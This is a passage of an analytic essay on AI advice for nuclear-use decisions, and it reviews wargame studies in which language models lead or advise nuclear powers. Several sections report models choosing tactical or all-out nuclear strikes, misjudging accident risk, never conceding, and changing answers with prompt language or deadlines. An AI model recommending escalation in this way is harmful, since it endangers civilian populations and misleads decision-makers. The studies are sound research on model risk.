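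It also treats escalation as something the opponent chooses. Pauly and McDermott (2023) name accidents, self-control and the control of others as the sources of nuclear risk in a crisis in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*. Even a very good profile of China's leader would be little help in predicting what a submarine captain would do after losing contact with Beijing.

If a leader expects the opponent to attack soon, holding back is not safe. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, analysed this problem for an all-out nuclear attack. He defined the "critical risk" as the chance of being attacked at which striking first and waiting look equally good:

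critical risk = (value of no war − value of striking first) ÷ (value of no war − value of being struck first)

Suppose that being struck first does 100 units of harm and peace does none. If striking first does 80 units, because many of the opponent's weapons would survive to retaliate, the critical risk (the chance of attack above which striking first does less expected harm than waiting) is 80%. If better tracking of those weapons cuts the harm to 20 units, the critical risk falls to 20%. An AI forecast of a 30% chance of attack would then favour striking first, whereas it would have favoured waiting before the tracking improved. Even an accurate prediction can therefore make nuclear war more likely.

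Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, wrote that his model was "in no sense a machine for providing answers" and was at most a way to ask useful questions. But he complained that policy-makers tended to reject such models as too simple and then rely on cruder ones they never spelled out. His complaint is still a fair reason to think that leaders can't avoid these sums by refusing to write them down.

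### What a rough estimate can settle

Hellman, who applies engineers' methods of risk analysis to nuclear deterrence, argues that even estimates accurate only to within a factor of 10 or 100 can help. Suppose that a model's estimates of p, the chance of general war, might be ten times too high or too low. If the model estimates 20%, the true figure is still at least 2%, so on the original figures the president should not fire. If it estimates 0.4%, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.04% to 4%, which is too wide a range to show whether the president should fire. An estimate would support firing only if it were below 0.08%.

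An imprecise adviser can therefore give a sound reason not to use nuclear weapons much more easily than one to use them, unless holding back is itself very dangerous.

Peters' commander, who has orders to strike and only has to choose how, needs less from the model, which might rank the options correctly even if all its percentages were too high. But Ben-Haim, who has developed a way to compare deterrence options without assigning probabilities, warns that uncertainty can reverse a ranking. Suppose a strike on a port has an estimated 10% chance of causing escalation, but the true figure could be as high as 60%. A strike at sea has an estimated 15% chance, and the true figure could be no higher than 20%. A commander who must keep the risk below 25% should choose the strike at sea, even though the port has the lower estimate.

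A leader may also reasonably distrust a probability because nobody knows how reliable it is. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mix. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg described this behaviour as deliberate and orderly, even though it does not fit the rule of minimising expected loss. A president who refuses to act on a machine's estimate of 0.4% is therefore not necessarily irrational.

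### Forecasting tournaments and a war without precedent

AI has become much better at predicting world events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI programs and ten professional forecasters assign probabilities to the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the team of professionals beat a team of the ten best programs by about 20 points per question. In spring 2026, on a set of 99 questions, their lead was only 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by the summer it was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual program.

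Another benchmark gives a similar result. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the people who made them worked largely alone and hardly updated them. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it uses superforecasters in its client work, and the Metaculus results weaken its objection because they compare programs with people in the same season. But Good Judgment also argues that the benchmark's questions are not the novel geopolitical problems, with little data, that decision-makers bring to it. This objection also applies to Metaculus, where typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter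 and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March.

To answer the Tesla question, a program can start with figures from earlier quarters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) attributes much of AI's success to its ability to ground almost every part of a forecast in historical frequencies and detailed analysis. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, says a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. But a program can't look up a historical frequency for war between nuclear powers.

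Some habits that work well in forecasting tournaments could also mislead in a nuclear crisis. Metaculus tells its own programs that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for questions about car deliveries, but it would be hard to apply after the first nuclear strike in more than 80 years, because it is unclear what the status quo would be.

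Tournaments are also poor tests of very small probabilities. If a tournament asked 99 independent questions about events that each had a 0.8% chance of happening, there would be a 45% chance that none happened, so the tournament could not reliably distinguish a program that said 0.8% from one that said 0.08%. In the expected-loss example, that tenfold difference can decide whether a president should fire. A study of about a million resolved forecasts found that forecasting platforms were accurate on the whole but systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

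Supporters can answer that human advisers have no data on nuclear wars either. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which studied some 2,000 national security officials, found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident". Their record is hard to check because important events are rare, and they seldom state how uncertain they are. AI could well be more accurate than these officials, which is all that Peters' argument requires. But a model's estimate could have half the error of an official's and still be too imprecise to show whether the risk is above or below 0.8%.

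AI's forecasting skill is most likely to transfer to the smaller steps that come before nuclear use. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) suggests testing forecasters on questions of middling difficulty, such as whether nuclear weapons will spread to more countries. In a crisis, similar questions might be whether China will move its launchers or respond to an attack on a radar site by attacking an airfield. Past crises and limited wars provide some evidence on such questions, including the 1999 conflict between India and Pakistan, both of which had nuclear weapons. A government could test a model on these questions for years before relying on it.

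### An opponent who knows about the adviser

Unlike Tesla's deliveries, an opponent's behaviour might change because a program has predicted it. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if AI becomes good at solving a particular problem, a clever opponent will try to change the problem. If China learned that an American model predicted it would back down after losing a base, it could deliberately do something else. AI Frontiers adds that an opponent could distort the model's predictions with false data, a weakness the model would share with early-warning software.

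Human advisers can be deceived too, and engineers can test a model against thousands of planted falsehoods before a war. An opponent's deception can also favour restraint. A country that hopes to deter a nuclear strike wants to look ready to retaliate, so it would push the model's estimate of p upwards, towards restraint. A country that plans a surprise attack wants to look calm, so the model would underestimate the danger of holding back, but this error would still favour waiting.

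The worst case is an opponent who bluffs about an attack to gain leverage. A false estimate of a 30% chance of attack is harmless if a leader's critical risk is 80%, but could start a war if it is 20%.

### What a leader could do with the advice

AI Frontiers doubts that political leaders would follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. If that is right, the advice would matter only when it agreed with what they already wanted to do. But presidents rarely see raw analysis, so a model is more likely to influence them through the staff who write the briefings and choose which options to include.

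Even a leader who wanted the advice would need more than a percentage. De Neufville points out that the probability of a single outcome is hard to act on, because decision-makers also need to know why the outcome is likely and what would change it. Calling in human forecasters for every alternative is too slow and expensive, but AI could answer a long series of follow-up questions.

In a RUSI essay, Keay prefers using AI to map possible paths through a crisis rather than to forecast a single one. Several specialised models might share the work, with one estimating military effects, another modelling the opponent's perceptions and another looking for ways to end the war. National security staff already divide their work this way, but they can examine only a handful of scenarios. Keay thinks AI could examine millions.

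Simulations can be useful even if they don't show how likely each outcome is. If one simulation in a thousand shows that a planned strike would also cut the opponent's link to its nuclear submarines, planners can check whether this is true and, if so, change the plan, without knowing how likely the simulated crisis was.

Keay reports that limited nuclear use in the simulations often stays limited, and that leaders tend to use nuclear weapons first when they are about to lose a regional war, before their country's survival is at stake. A president might easily mistake these findings for predictions. But the share of simulated wars that stay limited depends on the model and the material its designers gave it, and may differ greatly from the share of real ones. Even if real wars often stayed limited, that would not be nearly good enough. If 95% of limited nuclear wars stayed limited, the remaining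 5% would be about six times the threshold in the expected-loss example.

Leaders may also receive conflicting answers. Erskine and Miller (2026) note in *Computer says, “war”* that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which are likely to build their own AI systems. Disagreement between the systems could be useful in showing how uncertain their estimates are, but simply averaging the estimates might not help. In the summer Metaculus tournament, the ten best programs nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 programs trailed by about 12 points.

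### The nuclear taboo

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam and the Soviet Union left Afghanistan without using one, although neither opponent had nuclear weapons of its own. Many scholars explain this restraint partly by a nuclear taboo, a widely shared belief that using these weapons is unthinkable and not just unwise. Others think practical reasons, such as the fear of setting a precedent, are enough to explain it.

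One objection to AI advice is that it makes nuclear use more thinkable by scoring it like any other option. Supporters can reply that planners have compared nuclear options for decades without AI, and that a model can count damage to the taboo as a loss. If that damage adds 0.8 to the loss from limited use in the expected-loss example, limited use is no better than defeat even with no risk of general war. This reply should satisfy people who value the taboo because it prevents later nuclear wars, but not those who think the taboo protects people only as long as leaders refuse to make such calculations at all.

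The taboo also makes prediction harder. Everything a model could learn about how nuclear-armed states treat each other comes from a period in which none of them used nuclear weapons. That record cannot show how other countries would respond once a limited strike had ended this restraint. They might be so shocked that they stopped fighting, or they might conclude that the old limits no longer applied.

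### Who answers for the decision

Voters cannot remove a model from office, and courts cannot try one. Erskine and Miller fear that leaders will mistake a language model's fluent output for reasoned, even ethical judgement, and then treat the machine as responsible for the choice, which would let them "off the moral hook". Supporters of AI advice also want people to remain responsible. Keay says nobody can automate political responsibility or moral reasoning, and Peters says humans should never give up the decision.

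The harder problem is to ensure that the person responsible makes the choice. Suppose software multiplies the probability of each outcome by the loss it would cause, and recommends the option with the lowest total. Whoever sets the loss for general war makes part of the decision, just as whoever sets the weight of civilian deaths in a targeting program does. If they enter 100 instead of 1,000, the software will recommend taking up to ten times the risk of general war for the same benefit. It would be better for the software to give a range for each probability and let the president judge how bad each outcome would be. It could also show how bad general war would have to be for the recommendation to change.

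States also have to justify going to war. Erskine and Miller cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after which a British inquiry reassessed the government's original reasons. They warn that a state that relied on an opaque model might be unable to explain its decision, or even fully understand it. Software could keep a complete record of every question and answer, which would be better evidence than officials' memories of a meeting. But the record might not show why the model gave an answer, because a model's written explanation may not match how it reached its result. A president would need reasons that justified the decision without relying on the model's authority.

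Scholars disagree about how such advice would affect a leader's moral judgement. Erskine and Miller summarise work by Renic, who argues that AI advice prevents leaders from developing the moral wisdom and "tragic sensibility" that decisions about war require. They contrast this with Vold's more hopeful view that AI could strengthen commanders' reasoning by helping them picture a situation, narrowing the options and compensating for exhaustion. Both could be right about different leaders. AI advice might help an exhausted president who has thought hard about nuclear war for years, but be bad for one who has never considered it.

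### When the best advice is not to use them

Some of the best help AI could give would be an argument against using nuclear weapons. In the expected-loss example, the president hopes to turn around a war the country is losing. If failure counts as a loss of 1.2, because the country is defeated anyway and suffers further damage, limited use needs a more than 20% chance of success to be worthwhile, even with no risk of general war. Whether a few nuclear strikes would stop an invasion fleet depends largely on how many ships they would sink and how many others could replace them. Software can estimate these numbers much better than it can predict what China's leaders would do next.

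Keay's simulations give some support to this kind of argument. Decisive victories are rare in them, and the most common results are stalemates, pauses, or bargaining after severe damage. Keay developed similar views on when leaders would turn to nuclear weapons through exercises with human players, but the finding that decisive victories are rare still comes from simulations. This finding would be most useful for challenging officials who assume that a nuclear strike will work. They would have to explain what the strike would achieve that the simulated ones did not.

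Advice of this kind could also help a leader drop a bad idea sooner. According to AI Frontiers, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options early in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and abandoned them as the days passed. A model might find some of the weaknesses in such proposals within an hour. The leader's decision would then be better informed, which would probably make nuclear war less likely.

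But an adviser that always argued against nuclear use would soon lose its influence, because a president would know the answer before asking. It could also weaken deterrence if opponents found out. China might take greater risks over Taiwan if it believed the American president's adviser would recommend accepting defeat. To avoid this, a government could keep the advice secret and make clear that it would still retaliate against a nuclear attack. But that would not restore whatever deterrence came from the threat to use nuclear weapons first.

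## What language models choose in simulated nuclear crises

Since 2024, researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries, or asked them to advise real ones, to find out when they choose nuclear weapons. In most of these experiments, the models play a wargame, a structured simulation of a conflict in which the players make the decisions. The experiments can show how often models choose nuclear weapons and what changes their choice, but not whether a choice was right.

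### Two early experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models by having eight copies of the same model each run a country for 14 simulated days. Every day, each copy chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Each model was tested ten times from each of three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

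GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons in the simulations. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rarely did, in 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. But GPT-4-Base used them in about 7% of its actions. This version of GPT-4 lacks the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. It justified one attack by writing, "We have it! Let's use it." Some of its nuclear attacks may have come from confusion rather than aggression, since random choice from the list of actions would select any given one 3.7% of the time.

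All five models escalated early, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks in any of the three scenarios. In some runs, the measure of escalation rose by more than half in one day, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted these jumps. They called the study a proof of concept. They had given some countries conflicting goals from the start, which may have encouraged conflict.

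Unlike the study by Rivera and colleagues, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human players. The latest version of the study had 214 national security experts in 48 teams, up from 107 experts in 21 teams in the version published in conference proceedings. The teams advised an American president on a standoff near Taiwan between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats. In the second round, they had to respond after an American autonomous weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The game had no nuclear options, so it is only indirect evidence about nuclear decisions.

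The researchers asked three models to simulate such teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. The biggest difference was in the discussions, where the simulated players made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when told to argue. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change what the team did.

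This would be a serious weakness in the kind of model Peters proposed, which relies partly on profiles of China's leaders. Newer models may well be better at playing a character, but a government would need to check this before trusting such a prediction.

### Nuclear use in 95% of games?

The best-known experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), is a tournament between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, the players led two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

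On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

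The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Commentators often repeat that nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. Payne reports that in 95% of games both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, and that in 95% at least one side reached the level of tactical use. Both can be true, since each would be 20 of the 21 games.

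The second figure may be too high, however. Payne counts every action scored at 450 or more as tactical use, but two of the actions above that line are threats, one to attack major cities and the other a final warning. A model that threatened cities without using a nuclear weapon would therefore count as having used one. Payne mentions three cases in which a state's threat did not have its full effect on territory because nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon.

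Even with that correction, the models used nuclear weapons readily. They mostly discussed tactical strikes as a practical tool and showed little sign of the taboo on any nuclear use. GPT-5.2 was a partial exception, because it tried to limit its strikes to military targets. But only Gemini ever deliberately escalated from limited strikes to all-out war.

### Deadlines, accidents and missing concessions

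GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use more often, and won more often, when games had a deadline. In games that could run for up to 40 turns, it reached that level 17% of the time and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which the side holding more territory would win, it reached that level every time and won six games out of eight. On the last turn of one game it was losing, it used a nuclear weapon, and its reasoning included the statement that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat."

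Payne concludes that a model which looks safe without time pressure may not be safe with it. This is a good reason to test models with and without deadlines, but the deadlines may not explain the whole change in behavior. The games with deadlines also had more frightening stories. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive, and hesitating meant annihilation. In another, defeat would destroy the player's government, and players were told that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories.

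GPT-5.2 ended up in all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident. Under the game's rules, any action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of coming out one to three steps higher than the player intended. The opponent saw only the result and could not tell that it was an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game, one step below all-out war, and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, three steps below.

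GPT-5.2 did not choose to destroy cities, but its judgement was still poor. It described the campaign as "controlled" and "strictly limited". If the chance of an accident was 10%, and slips of one, two and three steps were equally likely, the campaign had about a 3% chance of becoming all-out war by accident alone. In the expected-loss example, in which general war is 100 times as bad as losing, any chance above 0.8% was too high.

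The list of actions included eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices.

Payne finds this alarming, but the scoring gave the models little reason to concede. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. The game ended if one side's lead grew large enough. A player that conceded while its opponent attacked would lose territory and get no credit for avoiding a nuclear war, whereas a real leader who concedes territory saves the country's cities.

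The models' forecasts are more relevant to Peters' proposal than their moves, because Peters wants a model to predict, not to choose. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's action 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. But between 6% and 11% of the forecasts, depending on the model, were at least 200 points too low. All the conventional military actions are between 40 and 100 points and the first nuclear strike is at 450, so an error of 200 points or more can mean that the model predicted a conventional battle and the opponent launched a nuclear attack.

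Some of the worst prediction errors came when an opponent's behaviour changed. In one game, GPT-5.2 had threatened but held back for 18 turns. Gemini noted this pattern and predicted a large conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons against it that same turn. A model that relies on an opponent's past behaviour can do well until the opponent becomes desperate, which is when a president would most need an accurate forecast.

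### Nuclear threats are common, use is rare

Models choose differently when they answer a single question than when they play a long game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) contains 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, written by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a technology company. Half are about how far a country should escalate in a crisis. The others are about acquiring nuclear weapons, stopping others from acquiring them, and arms control. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by putting in different countries and adding sentences that raise the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

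In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear use, or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Both models are Chinese, so the developer's country does not explain the difference between them.

Almost all of these answers were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it most often, at 1.9%, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all, at 58%. A single score for aggressiveness would not show both tendencies. Frequent threats carry risk too, because an opponent may respond by escalating. In Payne's tournament, the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

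On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. These differences may reflect the countries' policies rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Jensen and colleagues read a sample of the answers and found that a quarter of those for China referred to its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. It is useful for an adviser to know official policy, but leaders may not follow that policy in a war.

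Adding sentences to the text had a smaller effect. When the researchers added that the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, the share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. It did not change significantly for the other five models. When the researchers raised the possibility of a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek-V3.2's share changed significantly, by 5.4 points.

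A list of five options might force models into answers they would not otherwise give. To check, the researchers repeated a sample of the questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. Models picked it in 12 of 64 crisis answers and 28 of 72 answers on the other topics, then wrote what they would recommend instead. Two experts compared these 40 proposals with the original options. Both experts judged 20 of the proposals to be closest to the model's usual answer, and only one expert did so for another eight. Of the remaining 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative than the usual answer and four were more forceful.

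Most of the proposals combined several options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The multiple-choice format therefore seems to show fairly how forceful the models are, but it leaves out the conditions, which a president would want to know. The distortion is worse for arms control. Models rejected the listed options in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed conditional cooperation instead. Some models may appear to usually refuse cooperation on arms control mostly because conditional cooperation wasn't a listed option.

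The benchmark also has no human answers. Nobody knows how often experts would threaten nuclear use in these scenarios, so the results cannot show whether the models are too aggressive or too cautious.

### The same question, a different answer

Jensen and colleagues asked each model the same crisis question five times, changing only the order of the options. On average, all five answers matched only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. A model that gave its most common answer to each question 85% of the time would produce five matching answers about as often as the average model did.

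For 24% of the crisis questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. DeepSeek did this for 42% of the questions, and those questions accounted for 78% of its nuclear recommendations. A president who got a nuclear recommendation from DeepSeek would probably have got a non-nuclear one by asking a few more times.

Some inconsistency is reasonable. If two options are nearly equal, an adviser who recommends one of them three times out of five gives a more accurate picture than one who always picks the same option. But the president would benefit only if the staff asked the model many times and reported the split. Consistency also doesn't make advice good. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios, and it recommended nuclear use most often.

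Models are also inconsistent when they write their own answers. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) tested five models and found that their recommendations varied far more than differences in wording could explain. The recommendations varied less when the models were asked how to respond to a specific incident, perhaps because that question had fewer reasonable answers. Staff may therefore get more consistent advice by asking about one step at a time.

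The language a model reasons in can affect its choice even more than chance does. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a board-game version of a conflict over a resource. In the last round, the model advises a nuclear-armed country whose opponent has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate. According to the prompt, which does not mention civilians or ethics, the country's leaders expect the model to win. In one version, the country is already far ahead and will win without a nuclear strike. The table shows how often the models launched one anyway, in 30 runs for each language.

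| Model | Prompt in English | Prompt in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 79% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% |

To rule out differences in translation, Touchent gave Claude Sonnet the English prompt and told it which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Without any instruction about reasoning, the launch rate in English was 40%, so one sentence telling the model to write out its analysis in English more than doubled the rate.

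Claude Sonnet often raised moral objections that the prompt had not mentioned, and did so more often in Japanese. In English, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs that contained moral language and in 11 of the 17 that did not. The same tendency may have produced both the moral reasoning and the decision, so this difference does not prove that the reasoning prevented launches.

The game shows that a detail that should not matter, such as the language of the analysis, can reverse some models' recommendations. But it is too artificial to show how often a model would recommend a strike in a real crisis. A strike in the game carries no risk, and Touchent presented the scenario as a game partly because some models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes.

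### Steering models towards restraint

If small changes can make a model more aggressive, small changes should also be able to make it less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the calm-world version of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and tried changes that an official with no technical training could make. They scored escalation as Rivera and colleagues did, with −2 for a peaceful action and 60 for a nuclear one.

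| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Ask the model to weigh its goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Make its choice of words much less random | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Temperature is the setting that controls randomness. Elbaum and Panter also added a 50-word summary of research on escalation, which reduced the average score by only 8%. They argue that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature, since such simple steps achieve so much.

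The evidence for this is thin. The study tested one model, with ten runs for each change. Nuclear actions fell to zero when the prompt asked about de-escalation, but from only about six across the ten unmodified runs. The study did not measure whether countries achieved their goals, so a country that gave everything away could have scored very well.

A lower temperature makes a model stick to its most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is restrained. Several of Touchent's models launched in every run, so reducing their randomness would not have changed the result. Asking a model to think about de-escalation is more reliable, but it partly decides the answer in advance. An official who wanted a nuclear strike could just as easily ask the model to think about how to show resolve.

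### Why models escalate

Researchers disagree about where the escalation comes from, and the answer determines how a government could reduce it.

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear wargames, blame the texts that models learn from. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), they point out that the classic works of nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, while much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private, so a model's public training documents include the threats but not the doubts. Rivera and colleagues suggested a similar explanation in 2024 but did not test it.

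Touchent's results give this some support, since reasoning in Japanese may draw on texts that treat nuclear weapons mainly as a human tragedy. But no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and most launched almost as often in Japanese as in English.

Payne thinks the models themselves matter more, because they behaved differently in the same roles. Payne suspects that training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that a looming defeat could overcome this reluctance. Two other results also suggest that training affects a model's choices. GPT-4-Base, which had no such training, was aggressive, and in Touchent's game one model never launched when it was already winning, while several always did. However, companies do not publish enough about their training to confirm the cause.

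A third explanation is that the way the games are set up leads the players to escalate. League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, describe a small experiment in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. At first the players set their own goals and found ways to avoid war. They avoided war again after the researchers gave one country new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead told that country to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

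League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so the differences between versions could be due to chance. Suppose they had run two versions three times each, and all three runs of one had ended in nuclear use while none of the other had. If the versions made no difference, chance alone would still put all three nuclear runs in the same version, whichever one it was, one time in ten. Their players could write their own moves instead of picking from a list, which may have made peaceful solutions easier to find than in Payne's games.

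The games' rules and instructions may also help explain why models escalate. Payne's rules rewarded escalation, and Touchent's prompt told the models to win. In Touchent's game, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English when it was ahead or level, but launched in 90% of runs when it would otherwise lose. According to a history cited by Lamparth and colleagues, replacing human players with computer programs in early American wargames led to more nuclear use. Those programs had not learned from books on strategy, so such texts cannot explain their behaviour.

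The best evidence that the set-up matters comes from following one model through several studies. GPT-5.2 took part in three of them:

| What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Lead a country in a long crisis without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Lead a country in a crisis with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Advise a country that could strike without retaliation | 93–100% of runs |
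| Pick from five options in an expert-written crisis | Under 2% of answers |

The first two figures may include some threats, as explained above, and a long game offers more chances to use a weapon than a single question. Even so, the model's tendencies alone can hardly explain a range from under 2% to 100%. The set-up alone also can't explain why Claude Opus never launched in a winning position where GPT-5.2 always did. Most likely, the goal and the rules determine how attractive nuclear use looks, and the model's training determines how attractive it must look before the model chooses it.

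League and Dawson propose an experiment that would test part of this. Researchers would take one fixed version of one model and one scenario, and run it a few hundred times in four versions:

| | Model picks from a list | Model writes its own moves |
|---|---|---|
| Model sets its own goals | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Game sets the goal | Version 3 | Version 4 |

If nuclear use rose whenever the game set the goal, with or without a list of options, the goal would be a cause, but if it rose mainly when the model had a list, the list would be the cause. With 100 runs of each version, a rise from 20% to 40% would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

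This would not separate the effect of the training texts from the effect of the rest of a model's training. To do that, researchers could take a model that anyone can download, train one copy further on writing about de-escalation and another on writing about coercion, and run both through the same four versions. They could then repeat the test on copies trained on different amounts of human feedback.

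If the goal given to a model is the main cause of escalation, officials can reduce it by changing how they describe the problem. If the main cause is the model's training, they need a different model or a developer willing to retrain the current one.

### Do games between models tell us about human wars?

Panda and Reddie see wargames as a way to study how people think under pressure. They say a game's value comes largely from the discussion afterwards, when players explain what they did and why. In their view, a game played only by models provides information about models rather than people. They would rather use AI to write scenarios, answer players' requests for information and analyse the notes from games that people play.

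League and Dawson agree that such games reveal more about models than about how people would fight. But they argue that people and AI will probably make future decisions together, so models' behaviour is worth studying in its own right. Payne is more optimistic and thinks simulations could help explain real crises once researchers know where models reason like people and where they do not.

So far, that comparison is discouraging. Lamparth and colleagues ran the only one of these experiments with human players, and the models failed to reproduce the disagreements and differences in character that affect how a group decides. League and Dawson found that models may reproduce history instead of responding to the game. In their simulations of the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. Running a model thousands of times does not correct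 this tendency, because every run shares it.

Of Payne's 21 games, 20 reached the level of nuclear use and at most three ended in all-out war. This seems to support Keay's finding that limited nuclear use often stays limited, but it may be a result of Payne's rules. A game ended as soon as one side had gained enough territory, so a country that had just suffered a nuclear strike often had no further turn in which to retaliate.

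### Asking a model whether to use nuclear weapons

None of these experiments measured whether a model's advice was good. A model that recommends nuclear use in 2% of crises is not necessarily a better adviser than one that does so in 10%, because the right rate depends on the crises. In most of the games, the models also played leaders rather than advisers.

The results are a reason not to ask a model for a verdict. Its recommendation can depend on the deadline, the stated goal, the language of the analysis and chance, and a president who sees only the final answer cannot tell which of these produced it. Some of these influences are legitimate, such as a deadline that is a real feature of the crisis, which a good adviser would take into account. But the language of the analysis and random variation between runs should not affect the recommendation.

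Models newer than these are now in use and may be more consistent and better at forecasting, but greater capability does not guarantee more restrained or humanlike choices. GPT-4o matched the human experts on fewer actions than GPT-3.5 did, and two Claude models of the same generation, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, behaved very differently in Touchent's game. A government cannot assume that a new model will behave like its predecessor, even if both come from the same company.

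A military would therefore have to test the exact system it planned to use, with its own instructions and documents, and test it again after every update. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each question, shuffling the options and changing the country named. Staff could also do some of this during a slow crisis. If a model recommended a nuclear strike, they could repeat the question without the instruction to win, or add that defeat was acceptable. They could also have the model forecast the opponent's response to each option, and compare those forecasts with what the opponent had done so far.

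These checks would catch advice that depends on the wording or on luck, but not an error that the model makes every time.

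## How advice from a machine changes the human decision

An error that a model makes every time does harm only if someone acts on it. Supporters of AI advice count on a person to reject such errors, since their proposals always leave the decision to a person. But people sometimes accept software's mistakes and reject its correct answers, so the outcome depends on how well the person and the software decide together.

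### Trusting software too much or too little

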